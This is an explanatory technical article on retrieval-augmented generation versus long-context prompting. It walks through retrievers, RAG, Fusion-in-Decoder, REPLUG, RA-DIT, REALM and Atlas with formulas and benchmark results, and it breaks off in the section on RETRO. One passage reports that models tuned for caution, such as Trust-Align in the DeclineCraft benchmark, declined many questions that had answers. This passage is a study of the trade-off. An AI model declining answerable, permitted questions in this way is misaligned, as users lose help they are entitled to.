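# Retrieval and long context compared: when a language model can answer questions from a few retrieved passages instead of the whole text

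## The task, the two approaches and how they are scored

Retrieval and long context are two ways for a large language model to answer questions about text it did not memorise in training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system picks out a few passages for the model to answer from. In long-context prompting, the model is given the whole text, with no search step. Someone who wants one fact from a contract or a novel could use either. The first models could take in only a few pages, and according to Google's developer guide *Long context*, that limit led to the rapid adoption of retrieval. The limit has since risen about a thousandfold, which raises the question of when the search step is still useful.

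### Tokens, windows and attention

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. These pieces, called tokens, are short words or fragments of longer ones. By the rule of thumb in Google's *Understand and count tokens*, 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. To answer a question, the model starts from a prompt, which contains the question and any accompanying text, and adds one token after another. Most models in this comparison are decoder-only, like the GPT and Llama families, meaning that each token depends only on the tokens before it.

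The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. The prompt and the answer usually share it. Text outside the window cannot affect the answer, except through what the model retained from training. When a model answers from its training alone, researchers call it closed-book answering.

The model relates the tokens in its window to one another by attention. For each token, it computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, then combines information from them in proportion to the weights. In "the winner thanked her coach", the model would probably give "winner" a large weight when processing "her". A text of $n$ tokens requires $n(n+1)/2$ weights, which is about 8 million for 4,000 tokens and about 500 billion for a million tokens. Making the text 250 times as long therefore increases the number of weights about 62,500 times. *Retrieval Meets Long Context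 Large Language Models* (Xu, Ping and colleagues, 2023) says that pretraining a model on long inputs from scratch is expensive because time and memory grow with the square of the length.

Developers can reduce the work by using local attention in some of a model's layers. In these layers, each token attends only to the $w$ tokens nearest to it, so the work grows as $n \cdot w$. Google's Gemma 4 alternates local-attention layers with full-attention layers, according to the technical primer *Gemma 4*. The work in the full-attention layers still grows quadratically with $n$.

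### Retrieve, then read

A RAG system has a retriever, which finds passages, and a reader, the language model that answers from them. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) introduced DPR, a retriever that many later systems copied and whose steps are typical.

Before any question arrives, the system cuts the collection into chunks. Karpukhin and colleagues used blocks of 100 words; Xu and colleagues used 300. An encoder, a smaller neural network, then turns each chunk into a vector, which in DPR is a list of 768 numbers. When a question comes in, a separate encoder turns it into a vector of the same length, and the system scores each chunk $p$ against the question $q$ by the dot product of the two vectors:

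$$\text{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q)^{\top} E_P(p)$$

The retriever scores each chunk by multiplying its vector and the question's vector entry by entry and adding up the results. The $k$ chunks with the highest scores, called the top-k, go into the prompt with the question. Karpukhin and colleagues say $k$ is usually 20 to 100, while Xu and colleagues gave their models five chunks in most runs, with the most relevant first.

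The dot product compares separate vectors for the question and the chunk, so the system can compute the chunk vectors once and store them. Search software can then quickly compare a new question with billions of chunks. A network that processed the question and chunk together could measure relevance more accurately, but it would have to run on every chunk in the collection for each question.

The encoders have to learn which texts belong together. For each training question, Karpukhin and colleagues took one passage that contains the answer, $p^+$, and several that do not, $p^-_1$ to $p^-_n$, and adjusted the encoders to reduce

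$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)} + \sum_{j} e^{\text{sim}(q,p^-_j)}}$$

This quantity is near zero when the right passage scores far above the wrong ones. The wrong passages take almost no work to find, because the right passages for other questions in the same training batch can be used. The team also added one harder wrong passage per question, which shares many words with the question but lacks the answer.

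Older retrievers match words directly. The standard one, BM25, is still a common baseline. It would have trouble with one of the DPR paper's example questions, which asks who plays the bad guy in *Lord of the Rings*, because the useful passage uses the word "villain" instead. Comparing vectors can match the two terms by meaning. Word matching often handles exact names more easily, and some systems combine the two scores.

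Xu and colleagues compare a model with a retriever to a model with a very long context window that gives zero attention weight to every chunk the retriever skipped. The model saves the computation of attending to those chunks, but it can't get one back if the retriever was wrong to skip it.

The reader does not need to have been trained on retrieved text. In *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023) sort systems by whether they introduce retrieval during pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text), fine-tuning (further training for some task), or inference (when the trained model answers).

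### With and without a supplied document

In open-domain question answering, the system gets a factual question without a document, so the evidence has to come from the model's memory or from a large collection such as Wikipedia. In supplied-document question answering, the text comes with the question, and the system only has to find the right place in it. The open-domain task can be much harder. People wrote the questions in the SQuAD dataset while looking at a Wikipedia paragraph, and Karpukhin and colleagues note that scores on it fall from above 80% to below 40% when the system has to find the paragraph itself.

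The two standard open-domain datasets are Natural Questions, which has real Google queries with answers that annotators marked in Wikipedia articles, and TriviaQA, which has trivia questions from the web. For questions about a supplied document, much of the evidence comes from NarrativeQA (whole books and film scripts), Qasper (research papers on language processing, with some questions the paper does not answer) and QuALITY (stories and articles, with four answer choices per question).

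HotpotQA and MuSiQue belong to both groups. Their questions are multi-hop, meaning that the answer needs facts from two or more passages. For example, to answer "Where was the actress who first voiced Meg on *Family Guy* born?", a system has to learn from one passage that she was Lacey Chabert before it can look for another with her birthplace. Xu and colleagues used versions that supply a set of passages with each question, including distractors, which look relevant but do not contain the answer. Other researchers withhold these passages and make the system search Wikipedia for HotpotQA, or the pooled passages of all the questions for MuSiQue. A HotpotQA score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

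| Dataset | Text that comes with the question | Average length in tokens | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | none | – | exact match |
| TriviaQA | none | – | exact match |
| NarrativeQA | a book or film script | 84,770 | F1 |
| Qasper | a research paper | 4,912 | F1 |
| QuALITY | a story or article | 6,592 | exact match |
| HotpotQA | a bundle of passages, or none | 13,319 | F1 |
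| MuSiQue | a bundle of passages, or none | 16,198 | F1 |

Xu and colleagues measured these lengths, which vary a great deal. A Qasper paper would fill 0.5% of a million-token window. Its top 20 chunks total 4,658 tokens on average, or 95% of the text, so a model using retrieval at that setting reads nearly the whole paper. On NarrativeQA, the top 20 chunks cover 12% of the book and the top five cover 3%, which makes it a much harder test of retrieval.

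### Scoring one answer

Exact match gives a point only if the answer is identical to the reference answer, usually ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. For example, if the question is "Who first voiced Meg on *Family Guy*?" and the reference answer is "Lacey Chabert", the answer "the actress Lacey Chabert" scores 0 because of the extra word "actress".

F1 measures the overlap in words. Two of the three remaining words in the answer are in the reference, a precision of 2/3, and both words of the reference are in the answer, a recall of 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

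$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1}{\tfrac{2}{3} + 1} = 0.8$$

The answer "Mila Kunis", the actress who took over the part, gets 0 on both scores. A passage about Kunis in the role would be a good example of a distractor.

F1 penalizes extra words less than exact match does, but it gives paraphrases low scores. If the reference is "he drowns" and the model answers "he died at sea", the only shared word is "he" and F1 is 0.33, although the answer may be right. This is one reason NarrativeQA scores look so low. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Llama2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, scored 23.59 on NarrativeQA and 73.80 on QuALITY with a 32,000-token window and no retrieval. Blind guessing on QuALITY would score about 25. The two scores can't be converted into each other, so an average across datasets, which many papers report, mixes two scales.

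Recall at k, which scores the retriever alone, is the share of questions for which the needed evidence is among the top k results. If the first passage to name Chabert comes seventh in the ranking, the question counts as a miss at $k = 5$ and a hit at $k = 20$. Karpukhin and colleagues call the measure top-k accuracy and count a hit when any of the k passages contains the answer. On Natural Questions, their retriever, DPR, scored 78.4% at $k = 20$ and 85.4% at $k = 100$, compared with 59.1% and 73.7% for BM25. So for about one question in seven, even 100 passages from DPR did not contain the answer, and the model could answer only from memory.

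Multi-hop questions are harder for a retriever. If it finds each of two needed passages 80% of the time, and the misses are independent, it finds both only 64% of the time. The survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) lists questions with many hops as an open problem because errors in one hop can carry over to the next.

### Wikipedia, a novel and a million tokens

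Karpukhin and colleagues searched the December 20, 2018 version of English Wikipedia, without its tables, lists and infoboxes. They split the text into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each, or about 2.1 billion words. At 60 to 80 words per 100 tokens, that is 2.6 to 3.5 billion tokens, so a window of one million tokens would hold about one three-thousandth of it.

*Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) estimates that the first *Harry Potter* book runs to about 100,000 tokens, so a window of one million tokens would hold about ten books of that length. Some books are too long for that window. *MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on books of up to 2.5 million tokens.

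The leading models of late 2026 usually have a context window of one million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists that size for all four of its current models, Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the prompt can use at most 922,000, and the software directory TrustList gives the same two numbers for GPT-6.2 Astra, which replaced that model in November. Google gave the older Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,048,576 tokens, and AI Toolbox, a third-party guide to Gemini's limits in 2026, still uses one million. Models that anyone can download tend to have smaller windows, such as the 256,000 tokens of Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*.

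These are large numbers by past standards. GPT-2 had a window of 1,024 tokens in 2019, and Llama 2 had 4,096 in 2023, before developers learned to extend the windows of trained models with a little extra training. But windows would still have to be 3,000 times as large to hold the Wikipedia of 2018. Some developers advertise windows of 10 million or even 100 million tokens, but that Wikipedia would still fill about 30 of the largest. Feeding it to a model one window at a time would cost more than $20,000 per question at $8 per million input tokens, Anthropic's list price for Claude Fable 5.2.

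### What it would mean to substitute

People who ask whether retrieval can replace a long context may have quite different things in mind.

The narrowest standard for retrieval is that it match the accuracy the same model reaches with the whole text. To test this, researchers give a model the whole text, then only the top-k chunks, and compare the scores. The test works only if the text fits in the model's context window. Equal scores would suggest that the chunks contained everything the model was able to use. Retrieval can also score higher, because a short prompt leaves out most of the irrelevant text that could distract the model.

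A looser standard is equal accuracy with less computation, and here the models need not be the same. A model with a small window and a retriever may match one with a much larger window. On NarrativeQA, the top five chunks average 2,549 tokens, against 84,770 for the whole text. The model therefore reads about a thirty-third as many tokens and, with full attention, compares less than a thousandth as many pairs of tokens. Someone with thousands of questions about the same books might accept a slightly lower score for that reduction, but for a single question about a short paper, building an index may take more work than it saves.

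The two approaches also differ in coverage, because some collections, such as Wikipedia or a company's archive, are too large for any context window. On these collections, retrieval can't be compared with reading the whole text, so it is compared with closed-book answering and other search methods. Most head-to-head tests supply one long document or a small set, so they measure accuracy and cost but not coverage. A model that answers better from a whole novel than from retrieved passages still needs a way to choose what to read from three billion tokens. A longer window lets it read more of the retrieved passages.

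## Adding retrieval at inference and in fine-tuning, 2019 to 2023

In 2019 GPT-2's context window held about two pages of text, so a language model could use a large collection only if something else selected the text to put in its window. Over the next four years researchers attached search systems to models in several ways. Most of these systems are now of mainly historical interest because their models are small or outdated by 2026 standards. One design, pasting retrieved passages into the prompt, became the normal way to do retrieval.

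### Nearest-neighbour language models

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, used retrieval to predict the next token directly, without adding the retrieved text to the model's context window. They ran a trained model once over a text collection and stored one entry for every token in it. Each entry has a key $k_i$, the vector the model computed for the text before that token, and a value $v_i$, the token itself.

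To continue a text $x$, the system computes the vector $f(x)$ in the same way and finds the stored keys nearest to it, 1,024 of them in the experiments. It then gives each possible next token $y$ a probability that depends on how close the neighbours with that value are:

$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, v_i = y} e^{-d(k_i, f(x))}}{\sum_{i} e^{-d(k_i, f(x))}}$$

Here $d$ is the squared distance between two vectors. The last step mixes this distribution with the model's own:

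$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)$$

Suppose the text so far is "Dickens is the author of", and the search returns three neighbours. Two of them continue with "Oliver", at distances 1 and 2, and one continues with "Bleak", at distance 2. The formula gives "Oliver" a probability of 0.79 and "Bleak" 0.21. If the model alone gave "Oliver" 0.10 and "the" 0.20, then with $\lambda = 0.25$ "Oliver" rises to $0.25 \times 0.79 + 0.75 \times 0.10 = 0.27$. No neighbour continues with "the", which falls to 0.15, below "Oliver".

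Khandelwal and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, the method cut the perplexity of a model with 247 million parameters from 18.65 to 16.12 without any further training. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia reached 13.73 when it could search 3 billion tokens, while the same architecture trained on all 3 billion reached 15.17. The method helped most with rare patterns such as names, facts and near-copies of training sentences.

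The best $\lambda$ was 0.25 when the stored text resembled the training text and 0.65 when it came from another domain. For a model trained on Wikipedia and tested on books, adding a store of books lowered perplexity from 34.84 to 20.47.

None of these tests involved answering questions. The method is a weak way of reading because it uses only the token that came next in similar contexts and ignores the rest of the text. It also needs a search for every token it generates.

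### Dense Passage Retrieval

Question answering needs whole passages, and many later systems used DPR to retrieve them. DPR trains its encoders with a contrastive loss, which compares the right passage with wrong ones. Karpukhin and colleagues used a batch size of 128, so the system scores each question against 128 passages, or 16,384 pairs per batch. If the right passage scores 5 and the other 127 score 0, the loss is 0.62, and it falls to 0.006 if the right passage scores 10.

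The encoders started from BERT, a general pretrained language model, and with only 1,000 training questions DPR found the answer more often than BM25 on Natural Questions. On SQuAD it did worse than BM25, with the answer in the top 20 passages for 63.2% of questions against 68.8%. Karpukhin and colleagues suspect this is because SQuAD's annotators wrote their questions with the paragraph in view and reused its words. A weighted sum of the DPR and BM25 scores did better than either on SQuAD, at 71.5%, but slightly worse than DPR alone on Natural Questions.

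Better retrieval also led to better answers. With a reader that copies a span of text from the retrieved passages, the system scored 41.5% exact match on Natural Questions, compared with 33.3% for ORQA, an earlier system whose encoders needed an extra, compute-intensive stage of pretraining.

### RAG's original formulation

A reader that copies spans can't answer a question when the passages contain only clues to the answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) replaced it with a model that writes the answer, and gave RAG its name. The paper joined DPR to BART, a 400-million-parameter model with an encoder that processes the whole input and a decoder that writes the output token by token.

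The training data contained questions $x$ and answers $y$, but did not mark which passage $z$ was the right one. Lewis and colleagues therefore summed over the possibilities. They turned the retriever's dot products into probabilities $p_\eta(z \mid x)$, computed how likely BART was to write the answer given each passage, and added up the products. In one version, RAG-Sequence, a single passage has to account for the whole answer:

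$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x) \prod_{i} p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

In the other, RAG-Token, the sum is inside the product, so each token of the answer can draw on a different passage:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \prod_{i} \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

The difference is large when an answer combines two sources. For example, an answer might have two tokens and draw on two passages with equal weight. The first passage makes the first token 90% likely and the second token 10% likely, and the second passage does the reverse. RAG-Sequence gives the answer a probability of 0.09, and RAG-Token gives it 0.25. Lewis and colleagues saw this pattern when RAG-Token wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway. One passage had the most weight when the model generated the title *The Sun Also Rises*, and another when it generated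 *A Farewell to Arms*.

Training minimises $-\log p(y \mid x)$, which teaches BART to write the answer from the passages and the retriever to give higher scores to passages that make the correct answer more likely than the others do. If two passages start with equal weight and the correct answer has probability 0.8 with the first and 0.2 with the second, the first accounts for 80% of the answer's total probability, and training raises its weight above 50%. Lewis and colleagues updated only the question encoder and BART, because changing the passage encoder would have meant repeatedly recomputing the vectors of 21 million passages.

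RAG-Sequence scored 44.5% on Natural Questions and RAG-Token scored 44.1%. The 11-billion-parameter T5 model, answering without retrieved passages, scored 36.6%. On TriviaQA, RAG-Sequence scored 56.8%, slightly below the DPR system's 57.9%. When none of the passages retrieved for a Natural Questions item contained the answer, RAG was still right 11.8% of the time, whereas a model that can only copy its answer from the passages would score zero.

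### Fusion-in-Decoder

During training, RAG processed each of its five or ten passages separately. In *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, Izacard and Grave (2020) wanted a model to use up to 100 passages together without computing attention between all their tokens. Their method, Fusion-in-Decoder, started from T5 models with 220 million and 770 million parameters.

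For each passage, the system builds a block $b_n$ that contains the question, the title and the passage text. The encoder processes each block separately, and the system then joins the outputs into one long sequence, which *Modeling Multi-hop Question Answering as Single Sequence Prediction* (2022) writes as

$$X = [\text{Enc}(b_1); \text{Enc}(b_2); \dots; \text{Enc}(b_N)]$$

The decoder attends to all of $X$ while it writes the answer, so it can weigh evidence from different passages. Encoding the passages separately reduces the encoder's computation. Izacard and Grave cut each block to 250 tokens, so 100 blocks total 25,000 tokens. Full attention over them as one text would relate 625 million pairs of tokens, while separate encoding relates 6.25 million. However, no passage can affect how the encoder represents another, so the decoder has to make every connection between them.

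The larger model scored 51.4% on Natural Questions and 67.6% on TriviaQA, well above RAG. Going from 10 passages to 100 added about 3.5% on Natural Questions and 6% on TriviaQA. Earlier reader models that copy spans from the passages tended to perform best with 10 to 20 passages.

The model also had to learn to use 100 passages. When Izacard and Grave trained it with five passages per question and tested it with 100, it scored 37.8% on Natural Questions development data. Training with 100 passages raised the score to 46.5%. Giving the five-passage model another 1,000 training steps with 100 passages brought it to 45.0%, so a brief round of fine-tuning on longer inputs closed most of the gap.

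### Passages in the prompt of an unchanged model

By 2023 the strongest models were decoder-only, had more than 100 billion parameters and often ran behind a commercial interface that showed users only the output. Outsiders could not fine-tune those models as Lewis or Izacard had done, or extract the internal vectors that nearest-neighbour models need. *REPLUG* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) therefore left the language model unchanged and modified only its input.

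REPLUG retrieves the top-k passages and puts each one in front of the question in a separate prompt. It runs the model on all $k$ prompts and averages the predictions for the next token:

$$p(y \mid x, D') = \sum_{d \in D'} w(d, x)\; p(y \mid d \circ x)$$

Here $D'$ is the set of retrieved passages, $d \circ x$ is passage $d$ followed by the text $x$, and the weights $w$ come from the retriever's similarity scores and add up to 1. This is the RAG-Token sum with a frozen model. Because each passage gets its own prompt, REPLUG can use more passages than fit in one window, but it must run the model $k$ times.

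Shi and colleagues tested it on Codex, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, with 16 solved examples in the prompt and ten Wikipedia passages. Exact match rose from 40.6% to 44.7% on Natural Questions and from 73.6% to 76.8% on TriviaQA. An earlier experiment that pasted ten passages into a single Codex prompt had reached 44.2% and 76.0%, so the averaging added little. Context windows soon became long enough that later systems could paste all the passages into one prompt.

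Although the model is frozen, it can still train the retriever. Shi and colleagues took snippets of text whose continuation $y$ they knew, retrieved 20 documents for each and measured how probable the model found $y$ with each document in front. These probabilities define a target distribution,

$$Q(d \mid x, y) = \frac{e^{p(y \mid d, x)/\beta}}{\sum_{d' \in D'} e^{p(y \mid d', x)/\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how sharply the target favours the best document. Training moves the retriever's own distribution towards $Q$, so it learns to rank highest the documents that help this kind of model most. With the tuned retriever, Codex reached 45.5% and 77.3%.

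Fusion-in-Decoder had scored higher than this on Natural Questions with a model about 1/230 the size of Codex, but it had trained on questions from the dataset. Shi and colleagues point out that 32.5% of the test items overlap with the training set, which gives any model fine-tuned on the full set an advantage that has little to do with reading.

### Fine-tuning a large model to use passages

REPLUG relies on the model's existing ability to use a passage. In *RA-DIT*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 65B, a Meta model with a window of 2,048 tokens, to use passages. They built on instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on many tasks phrased as requests with good answers.

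The first step changes the language model. For each training example $(x_i, y_i)$ from a collection of 20 datasets, Lin and colleagues usually retrieved three chunks $c_{ij}$ and made three copies of the example, with one chunk in front of each. They then minimised

$$L = -\sum_i \sum_j \log p(y_i \mid c_{ij} \circ x_i)$$

which counts only the tokens of the answer. The 65B model did best after just 300 training steps. The second step tunes the question encoder of the retriever with REPLUG's method, mostly on plain text. At test time the system searches 399 million chunks from Wikipedia and the web, runs the model separately on each of the top ten, and picks the answer with the highest weighted probability.

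Lin and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 65B on questions from outside the training mix, first with no solved examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and then with five. The scores are exact match:

| Llama 65B | Natural Questions, zero-shot | Natural Questions, five examples | TriviaQA, zero-shot | TriviaQA, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 5.2 | 31.6 | 55.8 | 71.8 |
| Unchanged, with passages (REPLUG) | 28.8 | 42.3 | 72.6 | 74.9 |
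| Fine-tuned, with passages (RA-DIT) | 35.2 | 43.9 | 75.4 | 75.1 |

Fine-tuning raises the zero-shot score by 6.4 points on Natural Questions and 2.8 on TriviaQA, but with five examples in the prompt the gain shrinks to 1.6 and 0.2. A few examples therefore probably convey much of what the model learned from fine-tuning, such as giving a short answer in the expected form. The closed-book score of 5.2 supports this reading. Llama's developers had published a higher figure, which Lin and colleagues attribute to a looser count that marked a response correct if it contained the answer anywhere.

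Lin and colleagues also compared retrieval-specific tuning with ordinary instruction tuning on the same 20 datasets. They gave three versions of the model the same ten chunks and averaged the scores over six other tasks. Zero-shot, the unchanged model scored 44.3, the instruction-tuned model 47.8 and the model tuned with retrieved chunks 51.0, so ordinary instruction tuning accounted for about half of the gain. With five examples, the unchanged model was slightly ahead at 56.6, against 55.6 for the instruction-tuned model and 55.8 for the one tuned with retrieved chunks.

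*InstructRetro* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2024) lists RA-DIT's scores of 35.2 on Natural Questions and 75.4 on TriviaQA beside those of other models that use passages. Llama 2 70B, with passages in the prompt and no retrieval-specific tuning, scored 37.7 and 65.6. An ordinary instruction-tuned model with 43 billion parameters scored 37.0 and 78.1. The comparison is loose because the base models, the training data and the way of presenting passages differ, but it suggests that by 2024 a well-tuned general model could do about as well with passages as one trained specially for them.

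### What fine-tuning teaches that a prompt does not

A prompt can include instructions to ignore irrelevant passages, keep to the text or answer "I don't know", but these don't change the model's weights. Fine-tuning does, by training the model on thousands of examples in which the right behaviour lowers the loss.

RA-DIT trains a model to ignore bad passages by fine-tuning it on several copies of each question, each with a different retrieved chunk in front and the same target answer. Retrievers often return wrong chunks, and to lower the loss on a copy with a useless chunk, the model has to answer from its own memory. One test question asks what year the band that made the guitarist Charlotte Hatherley known was formed. The answer is 1992, but the top passage says that she first played with the band in 1997. The model tuned without retrieved chunks answered 1997, while the model tuned with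 them answered 1992, although none of the top three passages gives that year.

Tuning with retrieved text also makes the model assign a higher probability to the right answer when a passage contains it. Another question asks for the June 2016 population of the coastal town where Australia's Oxley Highway ends. One passage gives the right number, 45,698, and another mentions "in excess of 76,000 people" without a date. Given the first passage, the retrieval-tuned model copied the right number with a probability of about 0.84, against 0.68 for the ordinarily tuned model. Given the second, both models produced 76,000, the retrieval-tuned model with a probability below 0.01 and the ordinarily tuned model with 0.39. The system weights answers by these probabilities, so the wrong number had almost no influence on the retrieval-tuned model's final answer.

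The ordinarily tuned model's final answer to that question was "I don't know". It had learned to decline from SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the accompanying paragraph does not answer. Both models were trained on that dataset, but the one tuned with retrieved chunks was also trained to answer when the passages were bad, and it declined less often. Learning to decline conflicts with learning to answer despite bad passages. Answering from memory is useful for trivia, where the model may well have learned the fact, but not for a question about a private contract, where a model that can't find the answer in the passages should say so.

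Later work has treated declining to answer as a skill that needs its own training. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) points out that fine-tuning a model only on answers, always with enough evidence, gives it no signal about when to decline. Its method compares the model's tendency to answer with its tendency to decline at neighbouring levels of evidence, as the facts needed for a multi-hop question accumulate.

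Fine-tuning a model to be more cautious can also make it decline questions that have an answer. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of when models with retrieval should decline, tested two models called Trust-Align, fine-tuned to answer only from the retrieved documents. The 3-billion-parameter model correctly declined 89.3% of the time, up from 35.7% before the tuning, and the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 57.0% to 89.7%. But they attempted only about 43% of the questions that did have an answer, while every other configuration attempted at least 78.7%. Part of this difference arises because the benchmark also accepts answers from memory, which Trust-Align's training discourages. A third model, trained to decline without any retrieved text, scored lower overall than the model it started from.

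### Whether current models still gain

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give mixed evidence on whether today's models, which have all had far more instruction tuning than Llama 65B, need less help with passages. *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on five open-domain datasets. With passages in the prompt it averaged 40.7% exact match, and with a base adapter (a small set of trained weights added to the fixed model) it averaged 45.7%. Solved examples in the prompt narrowed the gap only from 5.0 points to 4.1, so here, unlike in RA-DIT, examples did not replace the training. In the runs with examples, the adapter added 7.9 points on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and nothing on TriviaQA.

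Fine-tuning can make a model worse at answering from retrieved passages. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to cope with distractors. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce given answers, cut its score on MuSiQue from 60.4 to 28.7 and also lowered its scores on the two other retrieval tests. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, avoided this damage but brought little overall gain on questions with retrieved passages. Its best variant reached 63.2 on MuSiQue but scored slightly below the untuned model on the other two tests.

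Retrieval-specific training is more clearly useful when earlier training has weakened a model's ability to use retrieved passages. *ChipLingo* (2026) adapted Qwen3-8B to the field of chip design software. Before the adaptation, a correct passage raised the model's score from 24.5% to 31.8%. Training on the field's texts and tasks greatly increased the model's knowledge, but a correct passage then lowered its score by 3.8 points. Further training on examples with good and bad retrieved passages restored the benefit. The final model scored 59.7% without retrieval and 64.8% with a correct passage. An irrelevant passage lowered its score by 2.3 points, compared with 4.6 before this last stage.

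For developers who fine-tune, the training strategy seems to make little difference to answer quality. Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tuned the retriever and the generator separately, together and in two phases. All three strategies improved exact match and F1 by about the same amount, but the computation they required differed considerably.

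The Qwen models in these experiments have 4 to 14 billion parameters and are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the results provide little evidence about whether the leading models would gain from special training. Lin and colleagues found a small effect once the prompt contained examples, which is a reason to expect smaller gains in the leading models. A stronger case for special training would require a gain over a current model that already has good instructions and a few examples in its prompt.

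## Pretraining decoder-only models with retrieval, 2020 to 2024

RA-DIT and the other fine-tuned systems learned to use retrieved passages only after they had been pretrained without them. Several groups instead gave the model retrieved passages during pretraining. They hoped that a small model could look up facts instead of needing billions of extra parameters to store them. This was difficult because searching a large collection at every training step takes a lot of computation.

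### REALM and the stale index

*REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) pretrained a BERT model by having it fill in blanks. Given "The ___ is the currency of the UK", the model had to restore "pound". For each sentence, it used seven chunks retrieved from 13 million chunks of Wikipedia, plus an empty document for cases where no lookup was needed. As in RAG, the probability of the right word was a weighted sum over these eight candidates.

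Training raises or lowers the score of each passage $z$ in proportion to

$$r(z) = \left[\frac{p(y \mid z, x)}{p(y \mid x)} - 1\right] p(z \mid x)$$

Here $p(y \mid z,x)$ is the probability of the right word $y$ given the passage, $p(y \mid x)$ is the average over all candidates, and $p(z \mid x)$ is the weight the retriever gives the passage. In one of the paper's examples, the word "Fermat" is missing from a sentence about drawing a triangle with a compass. BERT alone gives the word a probability of about $10^{-14}$. REALM gives it 1.0 with a passage about the Fermat prime 257, and 0.129 on average over the eight candidates. The bracket for that passage is $1/0.129 - 1 = 6.75$, so training raises its score. If "Fermat" has a probability near zero given a passage, the bracket is about $-1$ and training lowers that passage's score.

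Each such update also changes the encoder that computed the 13 million stored vectors, so the index becomes outdated. While the model trained, Guu and colleagues ran a second job that re-encoded the whole collection with a recent copy of the weights and delivered a new index about every 500 steps. Over 200,000 steps, that is about 400 rebuilds, or about five billion passage encodings.

REALM needed the index rebuilds. With an index 30 times as stale, its exact match on Natural Questions development data fell from 38.2% to 28.7%, below the 31.3% of ORQA, which used the same fine-tuning but lacked REALM's pretraining. On the test set, REALM scored 40.4% and ORQA 33.3%. REALM's score may understate the method, since *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* describes later experiments showing that REALM was undertrained during fine-tuning.

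Guu and colleagues also reset REALM's retriever and reader, one at a time, to their state before pretraining. The system scored 37.4% with only the reader reset and 35.3% with only the retriever reset, so the retriever accounted for more of the gain than the reader.

### Atlas and the price of a refresh

Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Atlas*, applied the idea to T5 models of up to 11 billion parameters, which read their passages with Fusion-in-Decoder. They estimated how much computation the index refreshes add to training:

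$$\text{overhead} = \frac{N \times P_{\text{retr}}}{4 \times B \times K \times P_{\text{LM}} \times R}$$

$N$ is the number of passages in the index, $B$ the number of examples in a training batch, $K$ the number of passages per example and $R$ the number of steps between refreshes. The two $P$ terms are the parameter counts of the retriever and the language model, and the 4 covers the extra work of a training step compared with a single run of the model. Their 3-billion-parameter T5 was about 25 times the size of the retriever. With 37 million Wikipedia passages, batches of 64, 20 passages per example and a refresh every 1,000 steps, the overhead is

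$$\frac{37{,}000{,}000}{100 \times 64 \times 20 \times 1{,}000} \approx 0.29$$

or about 30%. That is affordable, but the overhead grows in proportion to $N$. With five billion passages and the same settings, the refreshes would take about 40 times as much computation as the training itself.

Atlas also gives the clearest evidence on what this kind of pretraining teaches. Izacard and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the 3-billion-parameter model on only 64 Natural Questions examples:

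| T5 with 3 billion parameters | Exact match, 64 examples |
|---|---|
| No retrieval at any stage | 6.5 |
| Retrieval without joint pretraining | 9.0 |
| Pretrained with retrieval, retriever kept fixed | 39.9 |
| Pretrained with retrieval, retriever trained too (best method) | 45.0 |

Most of the gain came without changing the retriever. With 1,024 examples, the difference nearly disappeared, as the fixed retriever scored 45.3 and the trained ones scored 44.9 to 47.1. Izacard and colleagues concluded that pretraining mainly teaches the language model to use and combine retrieved text. REALM's retriever had more room to improve, perhaps because it started out much weaker. Before pretraining, it found the answer in its top five passages for only 13.9% of questions.

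The gain from 9.0 to 39.9 is far larger than any RA-DIT achieved, but it started from a raw T5 with no instruction tuning and 64 examples to learn from. The finished 11-billion-parameter Atlas reached 42.4% with 64 examples, nearly three points above Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. Fine-tuned on the full training set, Atlas reached 64.0%.

### RETRO's frozen index

If the retriever needs little training, a developer can freeze it and never rebuild the index. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues did this in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), eight months before Atlas. Their decoder-only model, RETRO, has up to 7.5 billion parameters. It searched 600 billion tokens during training and up to 1.75 trillion in tests.

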